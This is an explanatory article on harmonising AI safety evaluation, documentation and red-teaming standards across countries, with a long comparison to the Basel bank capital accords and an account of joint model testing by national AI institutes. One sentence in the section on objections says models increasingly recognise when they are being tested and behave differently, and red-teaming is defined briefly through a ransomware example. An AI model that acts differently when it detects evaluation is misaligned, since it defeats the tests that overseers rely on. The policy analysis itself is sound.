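# International harmonisation of AI safety evaluation, documentation and red-teaming standards

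## What is being harmonised, and by whom

International harmonisation of AI safety standards is the effort to align the requirements and methods of several jurisdictions, so that people in one country can understand and rely on a test result or safety report from another. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers take part. Most of the effort concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A developer usually sells such a model in many countries, and each government may want its own evidence that the model is safe enough.

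Much of the policy literature uses the word "interoperability" rather than "harmonisation". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) treats the two words as names for one aim, a simpler set of rules. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho et al., 2026) distinguishes them and describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. Taken broadly, harmonisation covers everything from agreeing on terminology to passing the same law.

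### One model, three countries

Imagine a language model called Heron, which one company sells in Canada, Germany and Singapore.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The company might give Heron 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, mark the answers with a program and report that Heron got 62 per cent right. The score depends on the conditions as well as the questions. The same model might reach 75 per cent with a better-worded prompt, more time to reason and several attempts at each question. Elicitation is the testers' term for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. Two teams that use the same questions but put different amounts of effort into elicitation will publish different scores.

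Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, ten security specialists might spend two weeks trying to persuade Heron to write working ransomware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies flexibility as the advantage of red-teaming over fixed question sets, since attackers can adapt to the system they are testing. That flexibility also makes red-teaming hard to standardise, because the outcome depends on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools Heron can use. A team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access.

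Model documentation is the written record of a model's design, capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Heron's might consist of a public "system card" and a longer confidential report to a regulator. It would report the 62 per cent result and the test conditions, list what the red team tried, and describe the filters the company added afterwards. A regulator in Singapore who watched neither test would have to rely mainly on these documents.

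In practice the categories overlap. Running thousands of stock attacks against a model and counting the successes with a program can be called either red-teaming or evaluation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses this ambiguity at length. Even "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), a group of government testing institutes, uses the word for a single set of tasks, while others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

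### Four meanings of "standard"

Someone who calls for an international standard on AI testing could want any of four things.

One thing being harmonised is the measurement method, meaning the instructions for running a test so that others can repeat it and compare the results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same for every model. It allows prompts to vary where the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability. It also tells evaluators to tune prompts on one part of the question set (70 to 80 per cent as a starting point) and to report the score only from the remaining questions. Rules like these would settle how testers in Ottawa, Berlin and Singapore question and mark Heron, but not whether a score of 62 per cent is alarming.

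That requires a threshold of acceptable risk, a limit that triggers some action when a model crosses it. Heron's threshold might be a score of 70 per cent on the virus questions, above which it could not be sold without stronger safeguards.

A process requirement specifies the steps the company must take without setting a standard for the result. The company might have to test Heron before every release, name a responsible manager and keep its test logs for five years, all of which it could do even if the model were dangerous.

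Last, a reporting format specifies what a document must contain and how to present it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) outlines a portfolio of evidence with an index, a table linking each test report to a legal provision, and a log of changes after deployment. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) call for a machine-readable label for each system, with comparable figures on bias and energy use and a summary of where its data came from. A format does not settle what to withhold. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours near-complete openness about methods but would withhold material such as test data on chemical and biological weapons.

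*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) classifies standards differently. It starts from five types (terminology, process, measurement, product performance, and interfaces between systems), then merges measurement with performance because the two overlap. The merger hides the distinction that matters most for harmonisation, since three countries can agree completely on how to measure Heron and still disagree about the score that should keep it off the market.

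Agreeing on method is easier than agreeing on acceptable risk, because evidence can settle much of the dispute. Two laboratories can run the same protocol on the same model and check whether their results match within the margin of error. But no experiment can establish how much added risk of a biological attack a society should accept in return for a better research assistant. Thurnherr (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, arguing that countries can use evidence to discuss the likelihood and consequences of an event, while each may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds.

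Existing practice fits this account. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates, and that international standards on software testing and machine learning mostly give procedures instead of performance levels. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in other sectors, such as aviation and nuclear power. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results.

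Agreeing on evaluation methods is easier than agreeing on thresholds, but it is still difficult. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Agreement on thresholds is also possible in some areas. For a narrow medical use, a standard can set the minimum share of true cases that a model must detect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* even treats safety thresholds for frontier models as a suitable project for a group of like-minded states. The obstacle is that countries differ in how much risk they will accept, and the size of that difference depends on which countries are involved.

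### From shared words to identical law

The weakest form of alignment is a shared vocabulary, where regulators in Heron's three markets agree on what "red-teaming" means, so that a sentence about it in the system card means the same thing in each. This already takes work. Chin and colleagues point out that even "privacy" and "security" lack universally accepted definitions.

A crosswalk goes one step further by matching one framework's requirements to another's in a table, without changing either. In October 2023, Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes it as a guide to meeting one framework's criteria by adopting the other. A crosswalk can spare Heron's developer some duplicated paperwork, but it does not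 oblige any regulator to accept anything.

With a common method, testers in all three countries examine Heron the same way. Each government can read the others' results and draw its own conclusion.

Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's test or certificate even though their rules differ. For example, Germany would accept a Singaporean laboratory's report on Heron instead of ordering its own. This depends on trust in the tester, and other industries already have a system for establishing that trust. National accreditation bodies check laboratories and certifiers, and sign arrangements under two international associations, IAF and ILAC, to recognise one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, counts a signature on such an arrangement towards a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation. This is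 a modest indicator, because an accredited laboratory can follow a procedure faithfully, but someone must first write a trustworthy procedure for frontier models.

The strongest form of harmonisation is a binding rule that imposes the same legal duty in every market. Countries rarely draft such a rule together. More often, experts write a voluntary text that lawmakers then make binding, as members of the Basel Committee, the forum of bank supervisors, do with its capital rules.

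The forms need not come in this order, since a government can recognise a foreign certificate without adopting the method behind it, but diplomats tend to picture a sequence. At a United Nations meeting, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability": shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 dialogue, with pathways towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates.

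### The case for common standards

Differences between rules invite regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a product, company or activity to fall under the least demanding rules. If only Germany required an outside red team, Heron's developer could launch first in the other two countries, or withhold from Germany the feature that triggers the requirement. Identical law does not fully prevent this, because different officials apply it in each country. The EU's AI Act, for example, is the same in every member state but provides for national "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will choose the sandbox that looks least strict.

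The best-known reason to harmonise is to prevent regulatory arbitrage. Thurnherr fears that developers might move to wherever safety standards are weakest, which would also endanger people in other countries because some AI risks cross borders. Governments might then relax their own rules to keep companies at home, known as a race to the bottom.

Companies' more everyday complaint is that they pay for the same work several times. One country may class a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, and Wasi and colleagues argue that the resulting duplicate assessments burden small firms most and favour large incumbents. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) describes a frontier developer's compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025) points out in *AI governance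 and standards* that developers often build AI systems from parts made in different jurisdictions, so a single product can face inconsistent requirements.

Common methods would also help regulators compare models tested in different countries, whatever legal use they make of the results. If Germany reports that Heron resisted 95 per cent of attacks and Singapore reports that a rival model resisted 80 per cent, nobody can rank the two without knowing that both tests used the same attacks and definition of success. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) expects mature evaluations to be useful even where jurisdictions differ on whether to make them voluntary or mandatory.

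### The case against

A standard agreed too early can preserve a bad test. ISO and IEC, the largest international standards organisations, typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. AI tests become outdated much faster, because many models soon score too close to the maximum on a given benchmark for it to distinguish between them, and because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Thurnherr adds that testing institutes which share too much may end up in a research "monoculture" in which nobody checks their common approach. A NIST draft of August 2026 gives organisations a procedure for building their own assessments instead of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). However, the draft covers AI systems of every kind, so it is weak evidence against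 common tests for the few frontier models.

The usual reply is to keep standards light and revise them often. Wasi and colleagues propose modular protocols with version numbers, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, wants evaluation science and best practice to advance alongside slower formal standards. These proposals address the worry that standards will become outdated better than they address the worry about monoculture.

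Critics also fear that harmonisation will settle on the lowest common denominator. A body that works by consensus can adopt only what its reluctant members will accept, so the shared text may omit requirements that a stricter country has in its own law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* accepts global standards for many process duties but wants precise European ones where EU law has no global counterpart. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to weigh the risk of arbitrage against that of fragmentation, and thinks this may push countries with similar interests to harmonise in clubs, despite strong obstacles. A club can set stricter standards than a worldwide body, but companies could avoid them by moving to countries outside it.

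Harmonisation also reduces local choice, in measurement as well as law. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark tests only for harms its designers included, and reports that non-English prompts revealed harms in a current model that English benchmarks missed. Toxicity tests from Western countries may likewise overlook coded hate speech elsewhere, according to Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026). If all three of Heron's markets had adopted one English question set, they would all have missed the same harms. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists attention to languages and cultures among the areas on which the Network's members agree. A common method can therefore include local tests, though this makes results somewhat less comparable.

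The strength of these objections depends on which kind of standard is proposed. A shared reporting format would remove much duplicate work and leave every country free to choose its own tests and limits. A common test method would remove more but risk lock-in. Neither does much to prevent arbitrage, because a developer with comparable test results can still take its model to the country with the loosest threshold. Preventing arbitrage, which is the benefit safety advocates want most, depends on common thresholds, and these are the hardest standards for governments to agree on.

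### Who does what

No single organisation controls all four kinds of standard. Formal standards are mostly voluntary until lawmakers refer to them, and the institutes that test models usually cannot punish developers.

| Kind of actor | Examples | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards bodies | SC 42 (the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI); JTC 21 (its European counterpart, under CEN and CENELEC) | Write technical and management standards by consensus |
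| Government testing institutes | UK AISI; CAISI in the US Commerce Department; the Singapore AI Safety Institute | Test models and develop evaluation methods |
| Intergovernmental forums | OECD; G7; United Nations | Agree on principles, vocabulary and voluntary reporting |
| Lawmakers | EU institutions; South Korea's National Assembly; California's legislature | Turn requirements into legal duties |
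| Industry groups | Frontier Model Forum; International Chamber of Commerce | Pool company practice and press for compatible rules |

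## The Basel accords on bank capital

Bank supervisors have been harmonising their rules for half a century, and advocates of an international AI standards body often cite this work as a model. The Basel accords, a series of agreements on how much capital banks must have, set both a method of measurement and a threshold. Governments have found this combination the hardest to agree on for AI.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that takes losses before depositors do, and most of it is shareholders' money. A bank that has lent out 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders, can lose 8 before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital because the same profit then gives them a higher return. A yearly profit of 1 is a return of 12.5 per cent on capital of 8, but 25 per cent on capital of 4. A bank with less capital can also afford to undercut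 its rivals, so a country that raises its capital requirement alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad.

### From a failed bank to a common ratio

On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day did not get the dollars it owed them. Much of the trading had gone through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, as Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), of the Basel Committee's secretariat, recount in *Bank regulation and supervision*.

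At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, set up a committee of supervisors at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The Basel Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between the home and host countries, so that no bank would escape supervision, but it set no capital requirement.

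The need for a common capital standard grew out of supervisors' practical work. In 1978 the Basel Committee recommended that home supervisors treat a banking group's worldwide accounts as a single set. In an example from Esho and colleagues, a parent bank has 20 of equity and invests 10 in a subsidiary, which then reports 10 of equity itself. Adding the two figures gives 30, but the group has only 20 because the same 10 is counted twice. Consolidated accounts correct this. They also remove a reason to set up subsidiaries in countries with low requirements, since the home supervisor can apply one requirement to the whole group. But a supervisor adding up a group across five countries has to know what each country counts as capital, and in the 1970s both the definitions and the required amounts differed widely.

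The push for a common amount of capital came mainly from the United States. Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, and the largest US banks had lent them more than the banks' own capital. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund more money to deal with the crisis. In return, through the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, it told US regulators to set minimum capital requirements and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital and by the late 1980s accounted for more than a third of international lending.

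Talks in the Committee went slowly. In January 1987 the US and British authorities announced their own capital agreement, implicitly threatening to apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year. The Committee published a draft for all its members in December 1987, and the governors approved the accord, now known as Basel I, in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

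### A public good or a transfer?

On the usual account, the accord is a public good. A bank failure in one country can damage banks elsewhere, so every country gains if all banks have more capital, but no country wants to raise its requirements first and lose business. A joint minimum solves this problem. In the official version, given by Esho and colleagues, the Committee wanted to strengthen the international banking system and remove a source of "competitive inequality".

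The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998) read the same events differently in *Redistributive Cooperation*. In their view, American politicians faced pressure from both voters, who resented paying to rescue banks, and the banks, which resented stricter rules. Higher capital requirements satisfied the voters, and extending them to Japanese banks compensated American banks at foreigners' expense. Japan would have preferred no accord, but once the United States and Britain had made their own agreement, it risked exclusion from the world's two main financial centres if it refused to sign.

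The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors. If every government had wanted the accord for the sake of stability, a threat would probably not have been needed to get one. But if the aim was to burden Japanese banks, the accord at first worked badly. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which made compliance easy while the Tokyo stock market was rising. John Wagster (1996) studied bank share prices around the negotiations and found that shareholders of Japanese banks had gained. Compliance became harder after 1990, when the market crashed and those unrealised gains shrank.

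A threat from two countries also cannot explain why virtually every country with internationally active banks later adopted the accord, including many that had no seat on the Committee. The two accounts probably describe different stages: pressure got the accord signed, and its usefulness to supervisors and to banks that wanted to do business abroad helped it spread.

### The 8 per cent rule and how banks got round it

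The 1988 rule was simple enough to work out by hand. Each asset had a risk weight, a percentage reflecting its risk. The bank multiplied each asset's value by its weight and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital had to be at least 8 per cent of that total.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
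| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Government debt of OECD members | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 | 12 |

The risk categories were crude. A loan to a multinational food company and a loan to a struggling restaurant chain both required capital equal to 8 percent of the loan, so a bank earned more per unit of capital on the restaurant loan, which was riskier and paid a higher interest rate. Greek and German government debt both had a risk weight of zero.

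Banks soon found ways to reduce their capital requirements with little reduction in risk. One was to shorten their credit lines. A credit line is a promise to lend, and companies tend to draw on it when they are in trouble. Under the accord, an unused line of more than one year counted at half its value, so a line of 100 to a company produced 50 of risk-weighted assets and required 4 of capital. A line of one year or less counted as zero and required no capital. Banks therefore sold lines of 364 days and renewed them every year. This lowered the risk only slightly, since a bank could in principle refuse to renew.

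Securitisation achieved something similar for loans. Suppose a bank has corporate loans worth 100 and expects to lose 1 on them in a normal year and 3 in a bad one. It sells them to a company created for the purpose, which raises the money by issuing bonds. To attract investors, the bank promises to cover the first 5 of losses. Losses hardly ever exceed 5, so the bank still bears almost all the risk it bore before. Yet its capital requirement falls from 8 to 5, because regulators capped the requirement at the most the bank could lose.

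In a further refinement, the special company made the loans itself from the start. US regulators then treated the bank's promise like an ordinary loan of 5 and required capital of 8 per cent of that, or 0.4. David Jones (2000), a Federal Reserve economist, described such structures in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord*. By his count, the ten largest US banking companies had more than $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding in 1998.

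In the 2000s banks combined the two techniques. They moved loans and mortgage bonds into companies that borrowed from money-market investors for a few weeks at a time, and protected those investors with credit lines of under a year. In August 2007 the investors stopped lending and the banks had to honour the credit lines. *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that the banks, rather than the outside investors, bore nearly all the losses.

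### Why regulators let banks use their own models

By the late 1990s the Committee knew that the 1988 weights were too crude. It decided to bring the requirement closer to the banks' own view of risk rather than write more weights, since a bank has little reason to dodge a requirement that matches the risk it sees. Large banks had already built their own models, with far more data than any supervisor had, and a 1996 amendment had already allowed banks to use internal models to calculate capital for trading losses. Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to loans, subject to the supervisor's approval. Esho and colleagues add that the Committee wanted to reward banks for getting better at measuring risk.

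For each borrower, the bank estimates PD, the probability of default within a year. Under the advanced version it also estimates LGD, the share of the loan it would lose in a default. A formula from the Committee turns these into a capital requirement K, as a share of the loan:

K = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ) − PD ] × m

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and m is an adjustment for the length of the loan. The Φ term gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the ordinary default rate, because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from provisions and interest income.

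If a bank has 100 of loans to large companies, with a default probability of 0.25 per cent, a loss given default of 45 per cent and an average term of two and a half years, the bad-year default rate is about 6.4 per cent. Subtracting 0.25, multiplying by 0.45 and adjusting for the term gives a capital requirement of about 4.0, half the Basel I requirement. The requirement would be 7.4 at a default probability of 1 per cent and 2.4 at 0.1 per cent.

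Every bank uses the same formula but supplies its own inputs. A bank with 200 such borrowers should expect five defaults in ten years if the true annual probability of default is 0.25 per cent, and two if it is 0.1 per cent. Ten years of records are barely enough to tell the two apart, yet using the lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold by 40 per cent. Under Basel II a bank could get that saving by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates, whereas under Basel I it had to restructure its business.

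Average risk weights at the largest banks have fallen steadily since the 1990s. Esho and colleagues observe that this does not necessarily mean the banks became safer, because their borrowing relative to their capital rose sharply before the 2008 crisis. They also report a persistent gap between modelled and standard risk weights, and differences in the underlying assets leave much of it unexplained.

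### The same portfolio, different answers

In 2013 the Basel Committee tested banks' own models by giving different banks the same assets to assess. In one exercise, which covered trading, a group of large banks each ran the same hypothetical portfolios through their models. For the most diversified portfolio, the resulting capital requirements ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million.

In the other exercise, which concerned loans, 32 large international banks reported their risk estimates for the same governments, banks and large companies. The Committee calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move if the bank used the median estimates instead of its own. For a bank reporting a ratio of 10 per cent, the change could be as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though for most banks it was smaller. At the extremes, two banks with the same loans and capital could therefore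 report ratios of 8 and 12 per cent.

Other findings in the study were more favourable to the models. The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, and differed mainly on the overall level of risk. In a wider sample of about 100 banks, up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights reflected differences in what the banks owned. Supervisors had caused some of the remaining variation by imposing different adjustments on the banks' models. Large companies, banks and governments rarely default, so data on their defaults are scarce. Estimates might well vary less for credit cards, where a bank sees thousands of defaults a year.

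An outsider comparing two banks could not tell how much of the difference in their capital ratios was real. During the 2008 crisis, investors stopped trying and instead compared banks using simple measures of capital relative to total assets.

### The output floor

The Committee's response to the crisis, Basel III, came in two parts. The first, largely agreed in 2010, raised the amount and quality of capital and introduced liquidity requirements. It also added a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital of at least 3 per cent of all exposures, regardless of their risk. The bank in the table above, with assets of 300, would need at least 9 in capital, however low its modelled risk.

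The second part, which the Committee completed between 2017 and 2019, dealt with the models. It barred them for some kinds of risk, set minimum values for the inputs and introduced the output floor. A bank with models must now calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with the models and once with standard weights. It may not report a total below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled total) and (0.725 × standard total)

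In the example above, the model gives risk-weighted assets of about 50 for 100 of corporate loans, while the standard weight gives 100. If these loans were the whole bank, the floor would raise risk-weighted assets to 72.5 and the capital requirement from 4.0 to 5.8. Once the floor applies, the bank gains nothing from a more optimistic model. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so the bank can still use a very low figure for one portfolio if its figures for others are high enough.

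Under the floor, a bank whose borrowers really do default once in a thousand years must hold the same capital as one whose optimistic model merely predicts that rate. This gives the safer bank a reason to sell its safest loans and keep the riskier ones. Basel I had the same fault, which the models were meant to correct.

In *Just get it done*, a speech he gave as the Committee's secretary general, Esho (2025) accepts that there is no perfect solution, arguing that simple rules are easy to exploit and complex ones turn out to be just as easy. The Committee therefore uses a leverage ratio and a risk-based ratio together, so that each catches some of what the other misses.

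### How a non-binding accord becomes law

The Basel Committee has grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, but it still has no legal authority. Its members promise to put its standards into their own law, and their procedures for doing so differ. The EU passes a regulation that binds banks directly. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, writes the standards into its rulebook. In the US, three agencies publish a draft, take comments and vote. Each procedure gives banks a chance to lobby for changes.

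To keep track of the changes, members review one another's rules. A team of supervisors from other countries compares the national text with the Basel standard, estimates how much each deviation matters, and publishes a grade on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Several countries amended their rules during the review to get a better grade. Poor grades have had less effect on larger jurisdictions. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it required less capital for loans to small businesses and exempted many derivatives from a new charge, but the EU kept both provisions.

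Investors also apply pressure, because Basel II introduced disclosure requirements so that outsiders could compare banks, and a bank with a weak capital ratio may have to pay more to borrow. Esho's account of the peer reviews, which have recently moved on to Basel III's final package, relies on this pressure. The Committee cannot impose penalties, but it can publish each deviation and let investors judge. This works only if capital ratios are roughly comparable everywhere, so differences between banks' models and between national rules weaken the accord's enforcement as well as its content.

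Access to foreign markets may matter more than either. Since 1991, US law has required the Federal Reserve to consider, before letting a foreign bank open a branch, whether the bank's home country properly supervises its worldwide operations. EU banks can apply the more favourable risk weights to claims on banks in a non-EU country only if the European Commission has judged that country's supervision equivalent to the EU's. These rules give a small country strong reasons to adopt Basel standards it had no part in writing. They put much less pressure on the US or the EU, because few countries are in a position to shut out American or European banks.

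### Basel III in 2026

All the Committee's members have implemented the first part of Basel III. The final package is proving harder.

| Jurisdiction | Most of the final package | Rules on trading losses | Output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | January 2027, with three years of relief | Phasing in, with temporary exceptions |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027; internal models from January 2028 | Phasing in to 72.5% by 2030 |
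| US | Proposed in March 2026; final vote expected in December 2026 | Part of the same proposal | None |

The US has reversed direction. Its first draft, in 2023, would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent. A revised plan in 2024 cut the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The agencies started again after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash". The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the new version as implementing the final components of Basel III, and forecasts that overall capital in the banking system will fall modestly.

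One Fed governor voted against the proposed reforms to US bank capital requirements (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would drop the output floor, but it would also drop many of the internal models that the floor was meant to limit. The largest banks would make a single calculation, with standard weights for loans and a standard formula for operational losses such as fraud, and would use internal models only for trading. This is stricter than Basel III on loans, since Basel III still permits models for many of them. It is looser on trading,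 because no floor on a bank's total requirement would limit how far the models can reduce it. For other banks, the weight on corporate loans would fall from 100 to 95 per cent, so that 100 of loans would require 7.6 of capital instead of 8. Most of these banks do little business abroad, and the Basel standards apply only to internationally active banks.

The American decision is awkward for the EU, where many large banks have the most to lose from the floor because they rely on models for their loans. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, expects it to leave Brussels with difficult choices. The French supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). Making the temporary exceptions permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033 of the options that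 Walker (2026) compares in *Rewriting the output floor*. The Commission intends to propose a wider banking reform by early 2027, according to Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026).

The EU has delayed its rules on bank capital for trading losses as long as its law allows, while waiting for other jurisdictions. The Commission postponed the rules twice, and a European Commission document describes the second postponement, in June 2025, as the last one available. In June 2026 the Commission adopted temporary adjustments instead. The rules will start in January 2027, but for three years a multiplier will offset the increase for banks whose capital requirements would rise, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives delays in other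 major jurisdictions as the reason.

The UK has reasoned similarly. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes the one-year delay to uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would act, and to concern for competitiveness and growth. The floor will then phase in until 2030, according to *Basel 3.1*, from the compliance site PillarIQ. The PRA remains under pressure despite the one-year delay for trading models. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, quotes specialists who think that several small differences in the US rules together give banks a larger incentive to use models there.

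### Is the consensus failing?

The argument that the accord is failing rests on these delays. The UK waited for the US, the EU waited for both, and each could say that it was only protecting its banks from the disadvantage of moving before the others. Canada, which had introduced the floor early, froze it at 67.5 per cent in February 2025. No government has renounced the accord, but governments are again competing on capital requirements through timetables and temporary exceptions, which the accord was supposed to prevent.

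Esho thinks reports that cooperation has collapsed are exaggerated, "at least somewhat". By late 2025 the rules on loans and operational losses were in force in more than 80 per cent of the Committee's member jurisdictions. The rules on trading and derivatives have been delayed, but they typically cover only about 5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. He also doubts that the package costs banks as much as they said it would. In a sample of 29 large banks, the median estimated increase in required capital fell from about 8 per cent in 2017 to roughly zero in 2024. He suspects that some banks had changed their portfolios and some had exaggerated.

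Esho was defending his own institution, and he spoke three months before the US published its new proposal. Counting jurisdictions also makes the result look better than it is, because the United States counts as only one. But he is right about the level of capital. Europe's large banks raised their core capital ratio from 6.5 to 13.5 per cent between 2011 and 2017, and none of the changes under discussion would come close to undoing that. Even the American proposal would leave capital well above its pre-crisis level.

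Agreement on how to measure risk is weaker. If the Fed adopts its proposal and the EU makes its exceptions permanent, a large American bank will calculate the risk of its loans using only standard weights, while a large French bank will use its own models, subject to a weakened floor. If both reported a capital ratio of 13 per cent, investors would again have to work out for themselves whether the two figures were comparable.

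## Joint model testing by national AI institutes

In the autumn of 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the same AI model on the same school mathematics problems. Their first scores differed by more than five percentage points, so they read one another's code to find out why.

### The Network

The three institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans in four areas: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development take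 part. The members made few firm commitments. Their work "may include" sharing the results of national evaluations "as appropriate", for example, and no member agreed to accept another's results.

The United States was the Network's first chair. In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new remit concentrates on how to measure AI systems, which is easier to agree on than how safe they should be. But NIST (2026) announced that CAISI, the US member, would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

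The members have run three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests | Who scored the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore | Programs |
| Languages, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | One AI judge and human annotators |
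| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two AI judges and human annotators |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | UK, EU, Australia | Programs |

All of these models are now old, and the scores reveal little about current ones. The lessons about method have lasted better.

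### The pilot

The institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together, so they chose Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly, and test sets on which they knew models already scored close to the maximum.

All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 96.4 per cent for the United States, 94.8 for Britain and 89.9 for Singapore. The teams traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the program that extracted the final answer.

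The method of extracting answers and the limit on response length can each turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the model writes, "She has 18 eggs left of the 24 she bought," a program that takes the last number in the text will record 24 instead of 18. If the length limit cuts the model off halfway through its reasoning, there may be no final number to record. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The American and British scores stayed 1.6 points apart, more than the sum of their margins of error.

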